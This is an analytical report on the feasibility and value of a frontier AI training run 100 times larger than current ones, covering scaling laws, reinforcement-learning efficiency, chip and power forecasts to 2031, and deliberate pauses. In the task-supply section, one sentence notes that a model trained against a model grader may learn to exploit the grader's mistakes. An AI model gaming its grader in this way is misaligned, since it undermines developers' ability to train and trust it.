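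Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, thinks reinforcement learning makes poor use of compute. Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* explains that a pass-or-fail grade gives at most one bit of information, and gives a full bit only when the model solves the task half the time. If an attempt takes a million tokens, the model gets at most one bit from all of them, whereas in pretraining it learns something from every token. Pretraining yields on the order of a million times more information per FLOP.

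Ord also compared benchmark scores for OpenAI's reasoning models. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, he estimated that 10,000 times more reinforcement-learning compute improves a model as much as letting it use 100 times more compute on each answer. In *How well does RL scale*, he guesses that matching the gain from one GPT generation, or about 100 times more pretraining compute, would take a million times more reinforcement-learning compute. By that ratio, 100 times more reinforcement-learning compute would be worth only about 4.6 times more pretraining compute.

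The information argument alone doesn't establish such slow growth. If reinforcement learning always needed a million times more compute per bit, a hundredfold increase in compute would still bring a hundred times more information. Returns would fall only if the inefficiency grew during training, as it may when tasks get longer. Bits also differ in value, so finding out that a program works may teach a model more than guessing the next word of an ordinary web page.

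The slow growth in Ord's estimate therefore depends mostly on the benchmark comparison, which uses few models. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) calls the data limited and adds that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls quickly. Reinforcement learning also started from a small amount of compute, so the early increases required little additional compute. Khatri and colleagues report that DeepSeek's R1-Zero used only 3.75 percent as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining.

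Later tests haven't settled the question. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares the S-shaped curve with a simpler rule in which every doubling of compute adds the same number of points. Both fit the data very well, because most runs end before the curve flattens. Predictions were reliable for up to twice the compute in math, and less reliable in coding and planning. This range is far too short to show the effect of a hundredfold increase.

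### How many tasks reinforcement learning needs

Khatri and colleagues used about 53,000 math problems, kept 1,000 for testing and trained on the rest repeatedly. The standard batch had 48 problems with 16 attempts at each. At that batch size, their longest run's 7,400 updates come to about 5.7 million attempts, or roughly 110 per problem.

Suppose a developer spent half of the target run's compute on reinforcement learning, using the sparse model with 13 trillion active parameters. Each token takes about eight operations per active parameter, two to generate it and six to train on it, so the model could generate and learn from about 625 trillion tokens. That would be 45 billion attempts of 14,000 tokens each, about the longest that Khatri and colleagues usually allowed. At 110 attempts per problem, the developer would need about 400 million problems, nearly 8,000 times as many as in their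 experiment.

Fewer tasks are needed if each one is longer. If each attempt took a million tokens, as a large software project might, about 5.7 million tasks would be enough. They would be much harder to make, since each needs a reliable grader, plus files and software for the model to use. If experts spent ten hours on each task and earned $100 an hour, the tasks would cost $5.7 billion. That is a large but not impossible addition to the $10 billion to $28 billion for the run's chip time. Models could also write many of the tasks.

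Tasks eventually stop being useful for training as the model improves. In the usual method, the software compares each attempt with the average of the other attempts at the same problem. If all 16 attempts succeed or all 16 fail, there is no difference to learn from. A developer therefore needs a steady supply of tasks that the model can solve only some of the time.

Good graders may be the tighter constraint. A computer can check a math answer or run a program's tests, but it can't easily judge a legal argument or a business plan. Another model can do the grading, but the model in training may learn to exploit the grader's mistakes. Tasks are easier to find for math and programming than for the broad knowledge that text provides, so reinforcement learning can replace only part of the missing data.

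### How much smaller the experiments were

The dense target run would have 33 trillion parameters. The table compares this with the largest model in several of the studies.

| Study | Largest model | Size of target model relative to it |
|---|---|---|
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 8.7 billion parameters | 3,800 times |
| Ni and colleagues | 8 billion | 4,100 times |
| Kang and colleagues | 3 billion | 11,000 times |
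| Yu and Xiong | 2 billion | 17,000 times |
| Min | 1.5 billion | 22,000 times |
| Kim and colleagues, 2025 | 1.4 billion | 24,000 times |
| Qin and colleagues | 0.6 billion | 55,000 times |

The difference in compute is even greater. Muennighoff and colleagues tested four passes over the data with 8.7-billion-parameter models, each of which took about 9×10^21 FLOP to train. The target run would use 14 million times as much compute. The longest reinforcement-learning run by Khatri and colleagues used 100,000 GPU-hours, which is at most about 9×10^23 FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic. The target run would use more than 140,000 times as much.

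A test much smaller than the target run could settle much of the disagreement about repetition. For example, a developer could train a 900-billion-parameter model for 6.6 passes over 2.8 trillion tokens, using 10^26 FLOP. Those passes would be worth about 16 trillion fresh tokens under the 2023 formula and about 4 trillion under Qin and colleagues' formula. The test would take less than a tenth of the compute of the starting run, so the leading developers could run it and may already have done something similar in private.

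## Tests of whether scaling laws hold a hundredfold further

Even with enough training text, the target run's model would predict text only slightly better than the starting run's. The standard formula implies that a hundredfold increase in compute removes about half of the error that training can still remove, or only 1 or 2 percent of the total error. Researchers have extrapolated such formulas more than a hundredfold with some success, but every public test used much smaller runs. The value of a small reduction in error is harder to establish.

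### What the formula predicts

A model's prediction error, or loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct next token, averaged over a test text. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A model with a loss of 1.8 nats typically gives the correct token a probability of about 17 percent. The 2022 formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, given in the first section, divides this loss (L) into three parts:

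L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because most sentences can continue in several ways. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size (N parameters), and the third is the extra loss from training on limited data (D tokens) for a limited number of updates. A and B set the size of these two terms, and α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow.

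With the compute-optimal choice of N and D, both terms shrink at the same rate as training compute (C) grows:

loss above the floor ∝ C^(−αβ/(α+β))

The original fit has α = 0.3392 and β = 0.2849, so the combined exponent is 0.155. A hundredfold increase in compute multiplies the loss above the floor by 100^(−0.155), or 0.49.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original data points from the colors in a published chart, fitted the formula again and got noticeably different values. Hoffmann and colleagues' fitting software had stopped before it reached the best fit, as one of the lead authors later confirmed. The new values imply that about 20 tokens per parameter is best, which is the ratio used for Chinchilla, whereas the original values imply about 70.

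| | Original fit, 2022 | Refit, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Floor, E | 1.693 nats | 1.817 nats |
| Combined exponent | 0.155 | 0.178 |
| Share of loss above the floor left after 100x compute | 49 percent | 44 percent |
| Loss above the floor, starting run | 0.068 nats | 0.040 nats |
| Loss above the floor, target run | 0.033 nats | 0.017 nats |
| Fall in total loss | 2.0 percent | 1.2 percent |

The two fits roughly agree on the share of removable error that a hundredfold increase would eliminate, but not on the amount, which is 0.035 nats in the original fit and 0.022 in the refit. Besiroglu and colleagues put the standard error of the loss floor at 0.03 nats, larger than the gain in their refit. The claim that the removable error would roughly halve is therefore much better supported than any figure in nats. Modern models also use different data and designs, so these amounts only illustrate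 the scale of the effect.

### How far the tests reach

The longest public extrapolation is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI trained small models with the same methods as GPT-4 but at most 1/10,000 of the compute, and fitted a curve to their losses with compute as the only variable. Shortly after GPT-4's main training run began, OpenAI used the curve to predict the model's final loss on the company's own code. OpenAI describes the prediction as highly accurate.

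OpenAI's test covered much more than a hundredfold increase in compute, but it was less demanding in one respect because the expected improvement was larger. Under the original 2022 fit, the loss would fall by about 0.4 nats between the largest of the small models and GPT-4, and by less than a tenth as much in the step to the target run. An error of 0.02 nats would be about 5% of the expected gain in OpenAI's test, but more than half of the expected gain from the target run.

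Meta chose the size of Llama 3 405B by extrapolating 3,800-fold in training compute, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Meta estimated the optimal size at 402 billion parameters, based on experiments that used between 6×10^18 and 10^22 FLOP. This is a weak test of scaling laws because performance changes little when a model is somewhat larger or smaller than the optimum, so a wrong estimate could easily have gone unnoticed.

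Marin, a community research project, published its loss forecast for a run of 10^23 FLOP before the result was known. The forecast was within 0.2 percent of the final loss, according to *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, Marin's page for one of its Delphi models. *Meta Models* (2026) compares several forecasting methods on the seven largest Delphi runs. The Marin team's forecasts missed by 0.018 nats on average, while the 2022 formula, fitted to the same family of small runs, missed by 0.149 nats. The formula's error is more than twice the gap between the starting run's loss and the loss floor in the original fit.

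| Test | Largest run used for the fit (FLOP) | Largest run predicted (FLOP) | Multiple | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | About 2×10^21 | About 2×10^25 | 10,000 | Final loss close to the prediction |
| Llama 3 405B | 10^22 | 3.8×10^25 | 3,800 | Used to choose the model's size |
| Delphi | 3×10^20 | 10^23 | 333 | Loss within 0.2 percent |
| Farseer | 4×10^21 | At most 7×10^22 | 17 | Average error 0.5 percent, against 2.7 with the 2022 formula |
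| Skaling | 10^21 | About 10^22 | 10 | Average error 0.7 percent, against 5.2 with the 2022 formula |

The last two rows come from attempts to correct the 2022 formula, which assumes that extra data helps models of every size equally. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Predictable Scale*, trained about 1,000 models and found that the benefit varies with model size. The 2022 formula's predictions were too low for models trained on little data and too high for those trained on a lot. Their replacement, Farseer, lets the benefit of data depend on model size. It predicted the loss of a 25-billion-parameter model, about four times larger than any used in the fit, to within 0.47 percent.

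Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, found similar errors and made a smaller change, raising the sum of the two shrinking terms to a power k:

L = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E

They also refitted all three formulas to Farseer's data with the same method. On the largest held-out runs, the average error was 2.46 percent for the 2022 formula, 2.43 percent for Farseer and 2.31 percent for Skaling. Farseer's advantage therefore seems to depend partly on the fitting method. All three errors are larger than the 1 or 2 percent by which a hundredfold increase in compute would lower the loss.

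Curves that fit small training runs equally well can give very different predictions for larger ones. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four published sets of training runs and searched for curves that matched each set at least as well as the standard fit. They then extended the curves to 300 times the compute of the largest run. The most optimistic and most pessimistic curves differed by 14x to 146x in the compute needed to reach the same loss. The search deliberately looked for extremes, so a typical disagreement would be smaller. But a curve with a higher loss floor and a steeper slope can look almost the same over the measured range as one with a lower floor and a gentler slope. The original 2022 fit and its refit differ in this way.

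The loss may have no floor. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) fits the 2022 formula and Farseer to 117 models trained on computer code. The 2022 formula gives a floor of about 0.22 and Farseer gives zero, though both match the data to within about 1 percent. If Farseer is right, developers could keep lowering the loss for much longer.

The largest run in any of these tests is 34 times smaller than the starting run and 3,400 times smaller than the target run. Leading developers can fit curves to their own runs up to the size of the starting run and extrapolate only the last hundredfold, but they haven't published those curves.

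### From lower loss to greater ability

Loss is an average over every token, and most tokens have little to do with any particular skill. A wrong digit can ruin a long calculation while adding almost nothing to the average loss. Scores on a task also tend to follow an S-shaped curve as loss falls, staying near zero or chance at first, then rising sharply with small further drops in loss before leveling off.

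*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reexamined 46 tasks from an earlier study of models of different sizes. Performance improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell on only 18 of them. On the others, it got worse, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, was too noisy, or showed no trend. Small details of the experiments also affected the results. One test of common-sense reasoning had an irregular trend in one research group's experiments and a clean one in another's, and changing the text used to measure loss could reverse which training data looked better.

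Forecasters usually predict loss from compute and then a score from loss, so an error in the first step carries over into the second. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) tests this method on the Delphi models. When fitted to the smallest models, the method predicted scores close to zero for the larger ones and missed by 16 to 24 percentage points. In a second test, the curve from loss to score was accurate, but small errors in the predicted loss still produced poor score forecasts.

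OpenAI had more success with HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. The company left out the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, and predicted GPT-4's pass rates from models with at most 1/1,000 of its compute. The forecasts were good for most groups, although GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest one. On another test, Hindsight Neglect, earlier models had done worse as they grew, so extrapolating from them would have predicted a further decline, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

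Better experiments may make forecasts somewhat more reliable. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that carefully tuned models with only a few million parameters still follow scaling laws, though it advises caution in extrapolating them. Averages over many tasks are also easier to predict than single scores, because irregularities partly cancel out. But *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) points out that post-training can change a model's scores without any change in pretraining compute. Even a perfect forecast of pretraining loss would therefore leave much of a finished model's ability unknown.

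### GPT-4.5 and the larger models of 2026

Released models also provide evidence, since users can see what a larger run achieved. GPT-4.5 was OpenAI's largest model when it was released in February 2025, but the site Transformer said it was widely seen as disappointing. Josh You of Epoch AI told the site he believed OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller Anthropic model. Grok 4, an even larger model, had a similar reception a few months later and wasn't clearly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.

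Neither model was a fair test of a hundredfold increase. Outside estimates put GPT-4.5's training compute at 3 to 20 times GPT-4's. Under the original 2022 fit, an increase of that size would remove 16 to 37 percent of the loss above the floor, while a hundredfold increase would remove 51 percent. GPT-4.5 also lacked the reasoning training that had just made smaller models much better at mathematics and programming. Its reception shows that a model with a larger pretraining run could do worse than one with better post-training, but not how much the larger run had added.

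The next large models did better. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos in April 2026, Big Technology's *Anthropic’s Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI’s Spud Next?* said that Mythos and a coming OpenAI model, code-named Spud, would show how much more models could improve by getting bigger. Anthropic gave Mythos only to about 50 partners because of its hacking ability, and the newsletter asked whether the company's warnings about that ability were partly marketing. In a June review, Epoch AI found that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear.

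Not all of this can be credited to scale. Mythos used perhaps 3 to 20 times as much compute as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI estimates that better training methods have the same effect as multiplying compute by 3 each year, which would amount to another 3.6x over the 14 months between the two announcements. The models also come from different companies, which used different data and post-training. To isolate the effect of scale, a developer would have to train a small and a large model on the same kind of data, give both the same post-training and publish the results.

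The overall trend doesn't separate the causes either. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale, and Epoch AI found that its highest score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. The same straight line fits the scores from 2025, when scaling paused, and from most of 2026, when larger runs resumed, though Claude Fable 5.2 scored above it in November. Models without reasoning training improved by only 6 points a year. That rate doesn't measure the contribution of scale, because those models also gained from better data and methods, and many of the best ones used little more compute than GPT-4.

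### The dispute over diminishing returns

Toby Ord, whose estimates for reinforcement learning appear in the previous section, argues more broadly that scaling brings little improvement for the compute it uses. Scaling laws show that more compute reliably lowers error, but also that each further improvement takes steeply more compute. With the exponent of 0.050 that Kaplan and colleagues measured in 2020, halving the loss would take about a million times more compute. Under the 2022 formula, an 88-fold increase is enough, but it halves only the part of the loss above the floor. Halving that part again would take another 88-fold increase and bring half as much improvement.

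Each dollar spent on the target run would buy roughly 30 to 100 times less improvement than a dollar spent on the starting run, even after allowing for cheaper chips. By the original fit, going from GPT-4 to the starting run lowered the loss by about 0.06 nats, and the starting run's chip time would cost roughly half a billion dollars. The target run would lower the loss by another 0.035 nats and cost $10 billion to $28 billion in 2030.

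*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) compares a developer whose training spending grows about 3.6x a year with one that always spends $1,000. Chips and methods improve for both. The richer developer pulls ahead at first, but its lead, measured in loss, peaks after about three years and then shrinks because both developers' models approach the same minimum loss. In the paper's data, cheap commercial models caught up with the best ones on a standard benchmark. A comparison of models by size was inconclusive, with the gap either constant or growing.

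The main reply is that customers pay for finished work, not lower loss, and the value of that work can rise sharply when errors become slightly rarer. A model that fails at 1 percent of steps and can't recover from a failure completes a 100-step task 37 percent of the time. If the failure rate per step falls to 0.5 percent, it completes the task 61 percent of the time, and the longest task it can finish half the time doubles from 69 steps to 138. Gundlach and colleagues find a related effect in their model, where the richer developer keeps its advantage for longer on tasks that require several correct answers in a row.

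Small differences in loss can also be meaningful. If two models' losses differ by as much as those of the starting and target runs, a formula in the same paper implies that an ideal observer would need only about 80 to 120 tokens of human writing, roughly a paragraph, to tell which model predicts it better.

Market size also matters, because an improved model serves every customer and its training cost is spread over all of the company's sales. At the revenue Anthropic is aiming for in 2028, a sales increase of somewhat more than 5 to 15 percent would cover both the target run's chip time and the cost of serving the extra customers.

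This reply shows only that the run could pay for itself. Nobody has shown that halving the loss above the floor halves the failure rate on useful tasks, and the irregular results for single tasks are a reason to doubt any fixed relationship. Ord establishes that error reductions get more expensive but says little about their value. Gundlach and colleagues accept that their conclusion may not hold for reinforcement learning and generated data, which can teach models skills that go beyond imitating human text.

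### Why a feasible run might not happen

A developer deciding whether to do the target run would compare it with other uses of the same chips. Andrew Lohn of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology described the choice to Transformer as a three-way trade-off between pretraining, post-training and inference (answering users). Most companies favored post-training in 2025, and another cheap source of gains could similarly delay the target run.

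If training methods keep improving 3x a year, they alone would match a hundredfold increase in compute in a little over four years. A company that relied only on better methods would still fall behind a rival that also used them in a larger training run.

Developers can also make the hundredfold increase in stages. Under the original fit, a run ten times larger than the starting run would achieve about 60 percent of the target run's reduction in loss with a tenth of the compute. Developers could then check whether the curve still held at that scale before committing to the remaining 90 percent.

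## Combined forecasts to 2031 and why they differ

Forecasts that cover money, chips, power and data together put the target run between 2028 and 2031. They differ mainly on how much of the world's computing power one developer will use for a single run and how long spending will keep rising.

### Combining separate limits

A training run needs chips, electricity and data, so the scarcest of these limits its size. Because nobody knows exactly how large a run each will allow, forecasters can give each limit a probability distribution, then repeatedly draw one value from each distribution, keeping the smallest each time. These smallest values form a distribution for the largest feasible run.

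Suppose power limits a training run to 1, 2 or 4 units of 10^29 FLOP and chips limit it to 1, 3 or 9 units, with the three values for each limit equally likely. The median limits are 2 and 3 units. If the two limits are independent, all nine combinations are equally likely. The table shows the largest feasible run for each combination, in the same units.

| | Chips allow 1 | Chips allow 3 | Chips allow 9 |
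|---|---|---|---|
| Power allows 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Power allows 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Power allows 4 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

Five of the nine results are 1, so the combined median is 1, below the median for either limit.

The limits probably won't be independent, though. An investment boom would pay for both power plants and chip factories, and a crash would hurt both. If power and chips were always low, middling or high together, the feasible run would be 1, 2 or 4, and the median would be 2.

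Epoch AI used this method in its August 2024 forecast, with four limits: power, chips, data and the latency wall. For power, it estimated the largest training run possible at a single campus and the largest possible across distant sites, where either electricity or the connections between sites could be the limit. It used the larger of the two estimates, since a developer can choose the better option. It also assumed a correlation of 0.5, on a scale from −1 to 1, between growth in data-center power and growth in chip production, because the same investment would drive both.

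Two of the other correlations seem to have the wrong sign. In the model, training runs tend to be longer when power and chip production grow faster. The researchers justify this by saying that developers will train for longer when power or chips are scarce, but that implies the opposite. If this is a mistake, it makes the forecast's range too wide.

In a rough reconstruction, the combined forecast depends considerably on how correlated the four limits are. Epoch AI's 80 percent range for the training compute that power would allow in 2030 was 2×10^28 to 2×10^30 FLOP, and earlier sections gave its ranges for the other three limits. If we fit a bell curve to each range on a logarithmic scale and treat the limits as independent, the combined median is about 1×10^29 FLOP, and the target run would have a 44 percent chance of being feasible by 2030. If all four limits moved together perfectly,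 the median would be 2×10^29 FLOP and the chance about 60 percent.

Epoch AI called a run of 2×10^29 FLOP "very likely" to be possible by 2030, which is more confident than its own ranges suggest. But its inputs were deliberately cautious. For example, it assumed data centers would get no more power than utilities and independent analysts were forecasting, and developers have since ordered gigawatts of their own generators.

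### Five forecasts and the dates they imply

Epoch AI's headline figure of 2×10^29 FLOP is almost exactly what six years of growth at 4.1x a year would give, starting from Llama 3.1 405B in 2024. The forecast is therefore best read as a test of whether the trend could continue. If it does, the target run would come in the first half of 2030. The trend implies about 6×10^26 FLOP for mid-2026, half of what the starting run used, so developers are somewhat ahead of it.

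*AI in 2030*, which Epoch AI wrote for Google DeepMind in 2025, relies more openly on extrapolation. It assumes that recent growth will continue unless there is a clear reason for it to stop, and finds no such reason before 2030. It projects that the largest models of 2030 will use 1,000 times the compute of the leading models of 2025. If training compute grows 4x to 5x a year from Grok 4, the target run would come between the end of 2028 and the middle of 2029.

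According to a footnote in the same study, the largest runs used about 2.5 percent of the world's installed AI computing power while running. The study projects that installed capacity will grow only 2.3x a year, so a run 1,000 times larger in 2030 would need nearly 40 percent of it, unless runs also got longer or used less precise arithmetic.

The AI 2027 compute forecast projects the world's total AI compute, not the size of the largest training run. It projects 100 million H100e by the end of 2027. The target run would need 12 percent of that total, so it could take place in 2028 if one developer controlled that share for six months.

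Nesov (2025), in *Slowdown After 2028*, bases his forecast on budgets. He extrapolates the rising cost of training systems to about $140 billion in 2028, enough for a run of 5×10^28 FLOP, and expects growth to slow sharply soon afterward. At the slower rate, the target run would come in about 2031.

The same forecaster's 2026 update, which supplies the estimate for the starting run, bases its compute projections on electricity supply. It projects that a leading company will have 10 gigawatts in late 2027, 17 in late 2028, 28 in late 2029 and 40 in late 2030. Between a quarter and a third of that power would go to one pretraining run the following year. These runs would use 2×10^28 FLOP in 2028, 8×10^28 in 2029, 1×10^29 in 2030 and 2.2×10^29 in 2031. Growth slows sharply in 2030 because the company would reserve its newest machines, which have enough memory to serve very large models, for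 customers and train on older ones.

| Forecast | Method | Main assumption | Target run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Smallest of four limits | One run can use 16 to 40 percent of AI chips | 2030 |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | Trend extrapolation | Investment keeps pace with the trend | Late 2028 to mid-2029 |
| AI 2027, 2025 | Chip production | World total grows 2.25x a year | 2028, with 12 percent of the total |
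| Nesov, 2025 | Budget ceiling | Spending stops rising after 2028 | About 2031 |
| 2026 update | One company's electricity | Runs last three months | Late 2030 or 2031 |

Most of these forecasts rely on Epoch AI's measurements of past growth, and the last two come from one person, so their agreement on 2031 counts for less than it would from separate forecasters.

### Longer lead times

In a 2025 article, Epoch AI argued that computing capacity would soon grow more slowly because larger projects take longer to build. Since the returns are uncertain, investors are more likely to fund growth in steps than to pay for a thousandfold increase at once. They would wait for the product of one step to earn money before deciding on the next. Each step lasts at least as long as the lead time, which is the time from planning a project to releasing the model it was for.

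| Compute investment | Main constraint | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Renting chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying chips | About 6 months |
| $3 billion | Building a data center | 1 to 2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | Building a very large data center or power plant | 2 to 3 years |
| $30 billion | Upgrading a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | Building a new advanced chip factory | 4 to 5 years |

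The article estimates that every tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to lead times. OpenAI had over $15 billion of computing equipment in 2025, growing 2.2x a year. At that rate it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but the longer lead times would delay this to about 2035. The $200 billion cluster for a six-month target run is near the bottom of the table, where the delays are longest.

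The size of the effect is uncertain, as the article elsewhere gives eight months per tenfold increase and describes four as plausible. Lead times can also shrink. xAI built its first Colossus data center in 122 days, and a developer can apply for permits before it has the money to build.

So far, the predicted slowdown has been mild at most. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI expects to triple its compute spending in 2026, and it forecasts internally that its capacity will rise from 1.9 gigawatts in 2025 to "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts, capacity would grow 2.5x a year, down from 3x a year between 2023 and 2025. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reported in November 2026 that compute capacity had grown 2.6x in a year.

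Investors have also waited less for revenue than the argument assumes. Lenders backed Anthropic's large TPU project before most of the company's revenue arrived. But companies planned much of 2026's new capacity one or two years earlier, and the longest lead times, for new chip factories, would affect growth only toward the end of the decade.

### When budgets stop rising

Nesov considers what happens after spending reaches a ceiling. Between the system that trained GPT-4 in 2022 and the one planned at Abilene for 2026, raw computing power grew about 160-fold, or 3.55x a year. Chip performance per dollar improved about 1.4x a year, and higher spending supplied the rest. Continuing at this pace would require a $770 billion training system by 2030, which Nesov thinks nobody will pay for unless AI has become far more valuable by then.

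Once spending stops growing, compute grows only as fast as chips improve. Nesov calculates that training compute grows about 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028, and that another 2,000-fold increase at 1.4x a year would take until about 2050.

Commenters on the essay thought this was too slow. One expected chipmakers' profit margins to shrink once demand growth slowed, which would lower the cost of a data center. Another estimated from the supply side that chip production would keep rising 1.3x a year and chip performance 1.2x, or 1.56x combined. At that rate, the second 2,000-fold increase would take 17 years instead of 22 or 23.

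Nesov replied that eliminating chip margins could save at most about 60 percent of a system's cost, equal to less than three years of growth at the slow rate. That is minor over two decades, but a 60 percent saving would buy 2.5 times as much compute for the same money, almost enough to get from Nesov's run for 2028 to the target run, which is 2.6 times larger. The slowdown is therefore a much stronger argument against the hundredfold increase after the target run than against the target run itself.

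### Slower compute and AI's abilities

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated how a compute slowdown would affect AI agents. They used the "time horizon" measure from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. An agent's time horizon is the length of software task, in human working time, that it has a 50% chance of completing. This length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

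In their model, the horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the quality of training methods. Methods improve through experiments, which also need compute. If a company's training and experiments grow at the same rate, this gives:

growth in time horizon = k × (1 + λ/β) × growth in compute

Here k measures how strongly the horizon responds to better training, λ measures how much additional experiments help, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. All three stay constant, so if compute grows half as fast, the horizon does too, and it doubles every 14 months instead of every seven.

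They then used OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028. With that slowdown, agents that can complete month-long tasks half the time arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. Agents that complete them 80 percent of the time arrive seven years later than the trend implies, because more of the progress toward that higher reliability happens after the slowdown begins.

Whitfill and colleagues tested one part of the model on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose members differ in compute but share the same methods. A single slope relating compute to time horizon explained about 91 percent of the variation left after allowing for differences between families and benchmarks. The fit flattened somewhat for the largest models, and two families are a small sample. The historical data also leave open whether more compute causes longer time horizons, because both rose steadily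 from 2019 to 2025 and would correlate either way.

The model also assumes that research is limited by compute, not by the number of researchers. This assumption rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve their own methods faster and faster without more chips.

### The case for faster growth

The best evidence that AI is already speeding up its own development comes from four METR researchers who spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. They concluded in November 2026 that the company was developing AI roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI models (Mother Jones, *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?*, 2026). The estimate covers scores on well-specified tests. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence as proprietary, so outsiders can't check it. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed that AI was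 speeding up the company's research but said it was "hard to say exactly how much".

Faster research doesn't by itself produce chips or power plants, and it could make the target run harder to carry out by shortening the best length for a run. By the formula in the section on training runs, that length is 8.6 months if methods improve 3x a year. If they improved 9x a year, twice as fast on a logarithmic scale, it would fall to 4.8 months, and a developer would need 1.8 times as many chips to finish in that time. Automation could help with supply if robots sped up construction or AI improved project designs, but Epoch AI's article on lead times calls these possibilities very speculative.

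Higher revenue is a more direct route. In 2024, Epoch AI suggested that investors might be persuaded to pay for much larger runs if a model such as GPT-5 earned more than $20 billion in its first year. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue has since far exceeded that amount. The potential market is also very large, since workers worldwide earn about $60 trillion a year.

An appendix to the 2024 forecast estimates how much consumption an economy might give up to automate sooner. If future well-being is discounted by 2 percent a year, reaching full automation in 20 years instead of 30 would justify giving up 26 percent of consumption every year, or about $4.7 trillion in the United States. The calculation assumes that consumption becomes unlimited after automation, which Epoch AI acknowledges is aggressive. It shows why someone who expects full automation would accept almost any price for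 the target run, but it doesn't help much in predicting what lenders will do.

Rapid growth could also drive up the price of computing. Clark, in the newsletter Import AI, describes an argument by the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel that bidding among AI companies could make compute ten or more times as expensive. At ten times 2026 prices, renting chips for the target run would cost $500 billion to $1 trillion. Developers with their own chips or long contracts would avoid much of the increase, so a boom might make the target run more likely at one of the largest companies but unaffordable for everyone else.

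### Deliberate restraint

Developers or governments may also decide against a run they could carry out. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei announced that the company would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment (making AI behave as people intend). Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the decision, according to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. He called six weeks substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

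The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind AI 2027, estimated in December that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The delay applies to one company's main run, while its smaller experiments and its competitors' work continue. If the compute used in the largest runs grows 5x a year, it grows by a factor of only 1.2 in six weeks.

Outsiders can't verify even this much. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post from Tech Trenches, points out that Anthropic is the only source for both the original and new dates. In its October filing, the company had already told investors about a delay of more than a month.

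OpenAI similarly paused its biggest training run for a few weeks after finding that its Astra model was extremely good at hacking, according to *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026). Rodriguez argues that companies won't hold back for long on their own, because each week of delay gives competitors a chance to win customers, investors and researchers.

Binding rules could have a much larger effect. Amodei wants the law to block the training or release of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety has improved enough. In July 2026, over 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, the Institute for Progress reports. The AI Futures Project has proposed delaying superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until 2040, according to Axios'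 *First look* (2026).

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as controlling when developers reach a given level of capability, so a pacing rule might not limit compute directly. If better methods brought developers to that level before the target run, the rule could stop the run years before a shortage of chips or power would. The run would be easier to carry out after a pause if factories kept producing chips during it.

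None of the five forecasts includes restraint of this kind, and adding it would be difficult. Governments are most likely to intervene when AI is advancing quickly, which is also when money and chips are most plentiful. Restraint would therefore rule out some of the earliest dates for the target run and affect later ones less.

### Changing one assumption at a time

A simple calculation shows which assumptions matter most. Suppose the world has 50 million H100e at the end of 2026 and the total grows 2.3x a year, as *AI in 2030* expects. The six-month target run needs 12 million H100e. If one developer uses 5 percent of the world total for it, the run can start when that total reaches 240 million, in late 2028, and ends in spring 2029. Each of the other rows in the table changes one assumption.

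| Assumption | Target run ends |
|---|---|
| Base case | Spring 2029 |
| One run uses 1 percent of the world total | Spring 2031 |
| One run uses 26 percent | Spring 2027 |
| Spending on chips stops rising after 2026 | Mid-2030 |
| Run lasts 90 days | Around the end of 2029 |
| Run lasts nine months | Early 2029 |

The assumed share of the world's computing power has by far the largest effect, moving the date by four years. The 26 percent comes from Epoch AI's 2024 model, which assumed that the largest company would own a third of all AI chips and use 80 percent of them for training. That share now looks too high, because OpenAI and Anthropic together used only 15 to 20 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and OpenAI used about half of its own to serve customers.

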